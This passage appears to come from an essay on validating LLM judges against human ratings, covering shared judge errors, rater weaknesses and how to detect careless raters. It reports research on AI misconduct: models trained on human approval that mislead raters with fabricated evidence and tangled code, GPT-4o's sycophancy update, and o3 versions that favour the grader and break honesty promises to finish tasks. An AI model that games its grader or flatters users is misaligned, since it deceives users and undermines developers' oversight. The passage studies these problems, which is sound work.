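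They started with 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming and mathematics, and answers from OpenAI's o3. A model then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One version reversed a cause and its effect, one removed an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. For example, one faulty database command deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. The model also wrote a short, casual comment explaining how to fix each fault, as a user might.

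Gemini 3 Flash, which had damaged the answers, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revised every faulty answer twice, once with the comment and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the faults with the comments and 86.3% without them, and the comments helped Qwen3-8B much more.

The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen resolved 53% with it and 26% without it.

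Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions, this time without the user's comment. The most informative cases are those where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem:

| Data and revising model | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer | Judge preferred the unfixed answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Synthetic, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.9% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
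| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge probably did better on Qwen's revisions because many faults that were too hard for Qwen were easy for a stronger model. A further test supports this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the fault. It chose the fixed revision in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the fault without help, but in only 72.2% where it had needed the comment. As in *No Free Labels*, the model was worse at judging problems it couldn't solve on its own.

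The judge could usually detect the faults when nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to its damaged copy in about 97–99% of cases. Revisions made without the comment contained relatively more style changes, and this polish seems to have distracted the judge from the remaining fault.

However, the judge's instructions covered helpfulness, clarity and tone as well as accuracy. Preferring an unfixed answer is a poor choice, but it doesn't mean the judge would have marked the fixed answer wrong.

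The results from real conversations are much less certain than those from synthetic data. People checked a sample of Gemini's decisions about which revisions had fixed the problem. Kappa was 0.81 for the synthetic data but only 0.24 for the real conversations, so some answers in the lower half of the table probably have the wrong label.

The judge's preferences give another reason for doubt. Across all the synthetic cases revised by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge preferred the revision made with the comment 27.2% of the time. Among cases where that revision fixed the fault and the other did not, the figure was 54.6%. In the real conversations, the same selection raised the figure only from 32.5% to 34.0%. Either the judge could barely detect these fixes, or the labels did not correctly mark them, so we can't treat 34% as the judge's accuracy on real problems.

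Don-Yehiya and colleagues also excluded positive feedback from their study because they wanted to improve faulty answers. Their findings show that a user's complaint can contain information that a judge lacks, but they don't show how often a thumbs-up does.

A rating alone probably carries less information than a comment. When the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash fixed about 3 percentage points more of the faults than it did with no comment. An explanation of how to fix the fault added about 9 points.

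Users may also have local knowledge. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles from 62 communities and asked native speakers to score models' answers. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so 9/11 means 9 November, and the solution is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for that date. A native speaker also accepted a longer form of the name that wasn't in the reference.

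Two LLM judges had the same information as the native speakers, including the reference answer. Each rejected 25–29% of the answers that people had labelled valid but different from the reference, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had simply labelled correct.

### Why more judges may not help

A second or third judge can catch these mistakes if it makes different ones, but the two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of their errors.

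Nguyen and colleagues used the judges' score only when both agreed, which left 1.78% of all responses without a score. The disagreements helped flag disputable answers, since people also disagreed about whether the answer was correct in 27% of these cases, about eight times as often as when the judges agreed. But this method could not flag an unfamiliar answer that both judges rejected.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provides a way to measure the overlap. Nine LLMs read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people.

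The calculation gives each judge a list with a 1 for every wrong verdict and a 0 for every right one. It then finds the correlation between every pair of lists. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't predict the other's, and 1 means that both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average across the 36 pairs was 0.391, which gives:

effective votes = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

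= 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Five judges provide nearly two effective votes. If the average correlation stayed at 0.391, adding more judges could raise that to at most about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

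Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent overlap. The largest overlap was between a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the overlap, reducing the effective number of votes to 1.94.

Some of these items were ambiguous, so the majority label may not always be correct. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes. On a task where judges chose the better of two answers, they provided 1.99 effective votes. The study didn't test the grading of long answers, where the overlap could be different.

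An average correlation can't tell us whether the judges share the errors that matter for flagged cases. To see the effect of a shared blind spot, return to the judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones. Suppose that 4% of all correct answers are missing from the references, and every judge rejects them. The judges' other errors are independent. The next table shows how often the judges are wrong when they all reject an answer that a rater endorses, again with a base rate of 0.8:

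| Judges that all reject the answer | All errors independent | Shared gap in the references |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 11% | 35% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 37% |

If the judges' errors were independent, an answer rejected by all three would almost certainly be wrong. But the judges share references that omit some correct answers, and more than a third of their unanimous rejections are mistaken. Adding the third judge slightly raises this share, because it may accept some wrong answers that the other two rejected, but it still rejects the correct answers missing from the references. Improving the references would help more than adding another judge.

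### Finding a blind spot by grouping cases

A single flagged case rarely reveals its cause, but a group of similar cases might. Suppose a developer sorts the 10,000 answers from the earlier example by how they compare with their references:

| Form of the answer | Answers | Flagged cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning and level of detail | 6,000 | 420 | 7% |
| Less specific | 500 | 250 | 50% |
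| Different name, number or explanation | 3,500 | 730 | 21% |

The less specific answers are only 5% of the total, but half of them are flagged. The developer could adjudicate 20 of the flagged answers. If 18 are correct, the rubric probably requires too much detail, and one new instruction might prevent many of the 250 disagreements. If most are wrong, the raters are probably accepting answers that are too vague.

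The results from *CulturalRiddles* show how an average can hide a judge's tendency to reject correct answers that take an unexpected form. Suppose one correct answer in ten takes such a form, and a judge rejects 27% of these answers but only 5% of the others. It would reject about 7% of correct answers overall, which looks harmless.

Grouping by topic or language can reveal other weaknesses. In *CulturalRiddles*, kappa between the judges and native speakers ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Low agreement in one language doesn't prove that a judge is weak in it, because agreement between native speakers also varied widely, from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda.

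The categories can be unreliable. Native speakers agreed well on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.80, but much less on finer labels such as "different valid answer". A developer should therefore prefer categories that are easy to define, such as answers that give a year where the reference gives a full date.

Small groups can also have high flag rates by chance. If a developer checks dozens of topics, some with only ten answers, a few will probably stand out even if the judge has no particular weakness there. The developer can rule this out by checking whether the pattern appears again in new answers.

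## Why do people endorse wrong answers?

People usually ask a chatbot questions they can't answer themselves. They can see whether the reply is on topic and easy to follow, but they may not be able to tell whether it is true. Some raters don't try to find out, but even people who try to be fair endorse many wrong answers. They may lack the knowledge or time to check, or the writing may persuade them. Training a model on their ratings can make the problem worse, because the model can learn what persuades them.

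### Too little time to check

A fair rater can check little in a few minutes, as the reading test by Wen and colleagues shows. Each rater saw a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. At 250 words a minute, a rater could read about a fifth of the passage in the three minutes allowed.

The raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Even before the model was trained on human ratings, they misjudged 41–43% of its answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people could answer these questions if they read the whole passage.

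### What an overall score leaves out

Raters can also give a good score to a text that contains an error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false claims, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

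The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. False claims and misrepresentations of information in the request lowered it much less. Because different people marked the errors and gave the scores, we can't tell from the study whether the scorers missed the false claims or saw them and didn't mind. Either way, a high score was weak evidence that a text was true.

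Few of these raters were careless. Hosking and colleagues sometimes planted a response that answered a different request, and the raters scored it below the genuine response over 97% of the time. But the raters also marked the planted responses as less factual, although an off-topic text can be true. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their other judgments. If so, a text that makes a good impression may seem more accurate than it is.

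### Confident writing hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or with authority. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their results with the crowd workers'.

The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the text sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd workers would therefore have rated a model as less accurate when it admitted uncertainty, even though it made fewer errors.

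Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. This doesn't prove that confidence raised the scores, since better texts may sound more confident. The researchers knew what the experiment was testing, so their own labels aren't perfect either. The models were weak by current standards, but the result concerns how people read, and a better model may make even fewer obvious mistakes for them to notice.

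### Votes for the wrong cake pan

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes on LMArena, the public voting site, and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, a user voted for an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. At equal depth, the rectangular pan holds 84% more. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, while the losing answer got it right.

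Surge sells expert annotation, so it benefits if developers lose faith in free votes from the public. It doesn't explain in its post how it chose the 500 votes or who reviewed them, and it gives no measurements to support its claim that voters spend two seconds on each choice. The 52% is a rate of disagreement, some of which probably reflects taste. In the MT-Bench study, human raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time when ties were counted. The two examples are clear errors, but they don't show how many of the other votes were wrong.

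LMArena does correct its rankings for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. The usual ranking gives each model a strength score and predicts the winner from the difference between two scores. The corrected version adds a term for each feature of style. With length alone, the formula is:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

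The number c measures how much voters favour longer answers. The calculation estimates both c and the models' strength scores from the votes. Suppose c is 1, the two models are equally strong, and A writes 300 tokens where B writes 100. The length term is then 200 / 400 = 0.5, so A's odds of winning are e^0.5 = 1.65, and it wins 62% of the votes. Without the length term, those extra wins would raise A's estimated strength.

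Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang also included headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the correction to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The correction lowered the rank of Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, which Surge says Meta tuned for the leaderboard.

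These corrections can't completely separate style from substance. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and then the correction takes away credit the model deserved. The corrections also change only the models' scores, so the vote for the wrong cake pan is still in the data as an endorsement, and anyone who uses individual votes to check a judge has to deal with it separately.

### Training a model to win approval

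If raters reward confident writing, a model trained on their ratings may learn to sound confident. Wen and colleagues tested whether this could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer.
- The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- The training reward is an automatic score that imitates human verdicts, because asking a person about every attempt during training would cost too much.

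Training raises the automatic score. The developer hopes correctness will rise too, but a model can also raise the score by exploiting human weaknesses that carried over into it.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two rewards. One was based on the judgments of people who had evaluated answers and arguments in an earlier experiment, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This was similar to how raters checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another.

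Thirty-five people then rated the reading answers and ten students rated the programs, on 250 questions per task. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The students could write and run their own tests on the programs.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | Share of wrong answers that raters accepted |
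|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Raters' false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the first reward and by 18.3 points on programming. After the model was trained with the first reward, raters misjudged more than half of its reading answers, which is worse than random guessing.

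The last column compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't have come from a change in which questions it got wrong. It can't have come from a drop in raters' effort either. Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

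Training had changed the answers in ways that made them harder to check. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the error easier to spot. After training, the arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing fabricated evidence. One rater agreed with an argument because of the invented statistics it cited.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

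The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness and had people rate their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than they had under the imitation rewards. On reading questions, the model had learned to choose the right answer, but training didn't reward it for explaining that answer well, and its unconvincing explanations left raters unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval alone might have preferred the less accurate one.

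### Was the experiment realistic?

Both models had only about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which was small even in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which they examined the code and reran part of the experiment.

They found that the code had cut each reading passage to fewer than 500 tokens before it reached the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Because the model couldn't determine which answer was right and the reward models couldn't check, there was little left to learn except persuasive writing. In the rerun, the trained model chose either A or B nearly every time, whatever the question was.

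Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with full passages, a newer model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, or repeat the human ratings.

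In a reply published with the LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defend the set-up. They argue that many companies also cut long texts during training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read long articles.

The reply is partly convincing. People do endorse answers without reading the sources, and some questions are too hard for the model to answer correctly. But a developer would normally give a model the text it is asked about, and the original paper didn't mention that this text was missing. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither the model nor its grader has the facts, and it probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary training.

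The critique does not undermine the human verdicts, because people with a reason to be accurate accepted up to 70% of the model's persuasive wrong answers, regardless of why the model wrote them.

### When users like harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between approval and benefit among real users. The study used an LLM classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that someone's partner is manipulative after hearing only one side.

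Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

The researchers studied a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations that the classifier flagged as moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

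Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted on the conversation in ways that went against their own values, or to have adopted value judgments that weren't theirs. Some, for instance, sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average, even though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

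This exception matters most for judging correctness. People who believe a false claim, unlike those who regret sending a message, don't know that anything went wrong, so they have no reason to withdraw a thumbs-up. The lower ratings in the other cases are less surprising because the classifier often recognised these cases by the regret users expressed in the conversation, and people who express regret are likely to give a bad rating.

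The classifier can be wrong too. A thumbs-up applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have liked one useful reply and ignored the part the classifier flagged. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more balanced answer.

The ratings come only from users who chose to give one, and Anthropic thinks they over-represent conversations that went especially well or badly. Who chooses to rate can change the approval rate a lot. Suppose 1,000 users get the same wrong answer and 200 notice the error. If 20% of those who notice click thumbs-down and 5% of the others click thumbs-up, the developer sees 40 of each, or 50% approval. If 5% of those who notice click thumbs-down and 20% of the others click thumbs-up, the developer sees 10 thumbs-down and 160 thumbs-up, or 94% approval. The answer misled 80% of its readers in both cases. We therefore can't infer how often a thumbs-up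 is wrong from a false positive rate measured with paid raters.

### How GPT-4o's flattery passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users, shows how a developer can miss this problem before release. According to OpenAI, the update looked good in most of its automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it.

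The company released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI believes that several training changes, including the use of thumbs-up data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

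Here the automated evaluations and the users mostly agreed, so comparing an LLM judge with users would have helped only if the judge had been set up to detect flattery. The warning came from a few experts whose impressions didn't match these results. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a release and will sometimes block a launch because of testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good.

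### When a judge can catch what people miss

A flagged case can reveal a persuasive wrong answer if the judge has something the rater lacked. On the reading task, this might be the full passage and enough computing time to search it. On the programming task, it might be the benchmark's full set of tests (an average of 34 per program). A judge that sees only the question and the argument can only judge whether the argument sounds right, much like the reward models that never saw the passage.

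The number of flagged cases can therefore be a misleading measure of how often a model fools people. Suppose training makes a model's 1,000 wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters accept 640 of them instead of 400, which is about the rise Wen and colleagues measured on reading questions. Suppose also that the judge at first rejects 85% of wrong answers, and that its errors are independent of the raters'.

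| | Wrong answers that raters accept | Flagged | Judge accepts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| After training, judge still rejects 85% | 640 | 544 | 96 |
| After training, judge rejects only 60% | 640 | 384 | 256 |

If the new style doesn't affect the judge, the number of flagged cases rises from 340 to 544, which is a clear warning. If the style also misleads the judge, the number rises only to 384, which a developer could easily overlook, even though the number of errors that nobody catches more than quadruples.

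An automated judge trained on human preferences may be especially likely to share people's weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which response people would prefer. Developers use such models as a reward in training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 responses to each, and had the model choose among them.

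The preference model chose disempowering replies about as often as random selection would have. It hadn't learned to favour or avoid them, even though its training had covered honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The prompts were artificial, so we can't tell from this result how often this happens in normal use.

A developer can test a judge for this weakness with a method similar to the one Hosking and colleagues used on people. The developer takes a set of answers known to be wrong, has a model rewrite each one once in a cautious tone and once in a confident tone without changing its claims, and counts how many of each version the judge accepts. If the judge accepts many more of the confident versions, its agreement with users is weak evidence that a confident answer is right.

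### Models that learn to please the judge

Replacing human ratings with an LLM judge during training carries a similar risk, because a model can learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user. This is hard to detect while the judge rewards good work, because a model that has learned to satisfy the judge then behaves the same as one that has learned to satisfy the user.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks.

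Suppose the first copy uses a certain style in 70% of its programs when the grader supposedly likes it, and the second copy uses it in 40% when the users supposedly like it. The 30-point difference suggests that the model gives more weight to the grader. A difference of zero would mean that it gives both equal weight, and a negative difference would mean that it gives more weight to the users.

The researchers first checked that the method worked on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so the model hadn't become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

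In another test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have thought training had improved it.

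OpenAI never released these versions, and the method covers only coding tasks. The increase also varied from task to task. The study didn't measure whether the model could convince an LLM judge to accept wrong answers, but it gives a good reason not to assume that a judge will stay as accurate when developers train a model against it.

Training against the judge could also change which disagreements deserve attention. In the 10,000-answer example, the judge rejects 85% of wrong answers, and when it accepts an answer that a rater rejects, it is at fault 20% of the time. Suppose a new model is trained against this judge, and the judge then rejects only 50% of the model's wrong answers. If nothing else changes, the judge is now at fault 45% of the time when it accepts an answer that a rater rejects. Meanwhile, the number of flagged cases, where the judge rejects an answer that a rater accepts,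 falls from 1,400 to 1,120. Evaluating the model with a different judge from the one used in training would reduce this risk, provided that the two judges don't share preferences.

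## How can careless or dishonest raters be recognised?

We can't tell from a single flagged case whether the rater was careless, honestly mistaken or trying to rig the results. If the same person has rated many answers, the pattern of their disagreements with the judge may help us tell.

A careless rater clicks without reading, so their errors have little to do with the answers and fall across all models and topics. A rater who reads the answers but gets fooled makes most of their errors on hard questions or persuasive answers, especially if a model has learned to mislead raters. Someone rigging the ratings favours one model or one claim, and their ratings often arrive in bursts or from linked accounts.

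Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated random and rigged voting with about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. When they made 10% of the votes random, one of three models rose five places in the ranking, another fell five and the third did not move. When they instead rigged 10% of the votes to favour one of the three, that model rose at least four places, whichever one they chose.

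### Counting both kinds of disagreement

An obvious way to look for bad raters is to count each person's flagged cases. In the 10,000-answer example, the judge rejects 25% of all answers, and 14% of all ratings are flagged cases. Some bad raters would compare with the typical rater like this:

| Rater | Rater endorses, judge rejects (flagged) | Rater rejects, judge accepts | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
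| Typical rater | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| Endorses everything | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Flips a coin | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Copies the judge's verdict | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The coin-flipper has fewer flagged cases than the typical rater, but rejects far more answers that the judge accepts. The rater who endorses everything has a normal number of total disagreements, but all of them are flagged cases. A developer therefore needs to count the two kinds of disagreement separately, though neither count can identify a rater who copies the judge.

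### Fourteen flagged cases out of forty

Suppose one rater has given 40 ratings, and 14 of them are flagged cases. At the average rate of 14%, we would expect 5.6, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.14 × 0.86) = 2.2. If every rating has the same independent chance of becoming a flagged case, the probability of 14 or more is:

P = Σ (from k = 14 to 40) C(40, k) × 0.14^k × 0.86^(40 − k) = 0.0007

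Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k ratings out of 40. The result is about 1 in 1,400. Approximating the distribution with a bell curve, a common shortcut, puts the count 3.8 standard deviations above the average and gives 0.00006, which is 11 times too small.

Fourteen flagged cases in 40 ratings would be strong evidence against a rater the developer already suspected, but weaker evidence if the developer found the rater by searching through everyone. Among 1,000 honest raters with 40 ratings each, there is a 50% chance that at least one would reach 14 flagged cases by luck.

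Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 raters endorse everything. Each has a 10% chance of reaching 14 flagged cases, so on average the test would catch one of them, along with 0.7 honest raters. About 40% of the accused raters would be honest.

Raising the threshold to 16 flagged cases would cut the expected number of honest raters accused to 0.05, but the test would then catch fewer than 3% of the raters who endorse everything. Collecting more ratings works better. Over 400 ratings, a rater who endorses everything would have about 100 flagged cases, while we expect 56 from an honest rater, a gap of more than six standard deviations.

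*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) applied a binomial test to votes on a website where people choose between two AI-generated 3D models. The test compared each user's votes with the community consensus and picked out the 31 of 8,096 users whose p-value was below 0.00001. Fewer than 0.1 would be expected by chance, so nearly all of the 31 really did vote unusually. But the other users aren't necessarily genuine, because half of all users had cast eight votes or fewer. At the 14% rate from our example, a rater with eight ratings would need seven flagged cases to get a p-value below 0.00001.

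Votes between models need a slightly different test, because a vote for the weaker model is more surprising in some pairings than in others. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, uses a method from Chatbot Arena. For each new vote, the method finds the share of votes on the same pairing that were at least as extreme, counting the new vote itself. If 4 of 99 past votes were, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. The method then combines all of a user's p-values:

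M = −2 × Σ ln(p)

A user who casts three votes with p-values of 0.05 has M = 18.0. At a significance level of 0.1, divided among five checks, the limit for three votes is 15.0, so the test would flag this user. If the user also casts seven ordinary votes with p-values of 0.5, M rises to 27.7, but the limit for ten votes is 35.0, so the test would not flag them.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports a trial of this method on 25 abnormal users, who entered repetitive or meaningless prompts such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users. At the same significance level, the test flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one normal user. The 12 abnormal users it missed had behaved strangely only some of the time.

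### Honest raters who look guilty

The binomial test assumes all raters see similar questions. On a hard subject where only half of the answers are correct, raters with the same error rates as before would have 21.5% of their cases flagged instead of 14%. If 1,000 honest raters each gave 40 ratings on that subject alone, about 35 of them would reach 14 flagged cases, 50 times as many as before. A fairer test would compare each rater's number of flagged cases with the number expected for the questions they saw, which here is 8.6 instead of 5.6.

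Real crowd workers also disagree more on harder material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 crowd workers labelled political texts and disagreed more on those that also divided LLMs or the human coders. Difficulty was only part of the explanation, because the crowd workers agreed less with the human coders even on the more reliable tasks.

On open-ended questions, even careful people may hardly agree. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students to evaluate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but their kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models and the quality they were judging. A filter that removes raters who disagree with others could easily have removed some of these students. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the model rankings that each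 user's votes imply, because people who disagree about single answers often agree about which model is better.

A rater who knows more than the judge can look especially careless or dishonest. Suppose an expert never makes a mistake, and 80% of the answers on their subject are correct, but the judge wrongly rejects 45% of the correct ones. On average, 14.4 of the expert's 40 ratings would be flagged as disagreements, and the judge would be wrong in all of them.

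Comparing raters with one another carries a similar risk. Voters on 3D Arena favoured bright, attractive 3D models, while Ebert notes that professionals need models with a clean structure that they can animate and edit. A professional who voted for models with a clean structure would disagree with most voters and could be mistaken for a careless rater.

Checking a few of the expert's flagged cases would show that the judge was wrong. When several people have rated the same answers, a statistical method such as the Dawid–Skene model can also estimate how often each rater is wrong.

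### Checks that don't rely on the judge

A developer can mix questions with verified answers into the rating tasks. Given 20 wrong answers, the typical rater in our example endorses 8, a coin-flipper 10 and someone who endorses everything 20. The coin-flipper is hard to spot this way, so the developer should include correct answers too. Given 20 correct answers, the typical rater endorses 18 and the coin-flipper 10. Some of the wrong answers should be obviously wrong and others persuasive, because a careless rater misses both kinds, while someone who is trying mainly misses the persuasive ones.

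Careless raters can make data more expensive to collect. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowd workers to decide whether "they" was singular or plural in a text, and had to discard the work of 23. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number from local students cost $68.75, and the students were more accurate. Choosing experienced crowd workers helps, but it doesn't guarantee consistent ratings. Nahum and colleagues found that their crowd workers agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance, and that even the experienced ones were inconsistent.

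Response time is an easier check. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word answer takes more than a minute and a half to read, so someone who rates it after five seconds can't have read it all. But an expert may spot a serious error in the first line. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues also showed that a slow rater isn't necessarily a good one.

Showing the same answer twice can also help to identify raters who flip a coin, because they repeat their first rating only half of the time. It doesn't help with raters who endorse everything, since they always repeat theirs. However, the developer shouldn't expect perfect consistency from honest raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in two datasets of human ratings was inconsistent on similar prompts.

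A person's ratings may also change during a session, possibly because of working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit ratings for such shifts. Someone who does well on the verified questions in the first hour and badly in the third may just need a break.

### Raters who submit an LLM's answers

Some crowd workers have an LLM do the task for them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers did this when summarising abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Copying and pasting is one sign. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the task with 168 workers on another site, Prolific, and used a classifier to detect AI-written summaries. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries when the worker had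 copied text, but only 9% when they hadn't.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed LLM use. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and very fast completion, each reported by 28 of the 44. LLM use may be more common than these figures suggest, because researchers with more experience were more likely to have noticed it. Many had tried warnings and attention checks, but a warning might also give workers the idea of using an LLM. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

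A thumbs-up or a label has no writing style, so it offers fewer clues. Dishonest labels can even look like excellent work. If a crowd worker submits verdicts from the same model that the developer uses as a judge, the worker and the judge will agree on nearly everything. The developer might conclude that both are reliable, when the same model produced both sets of verdicts.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a test for careless or dishonest raters. The researcher has an LLM label the questions and groups those that received the same label. Within each group, the test measures how often two raters agree on the same question and subtracts how often their labels match on two different questions.

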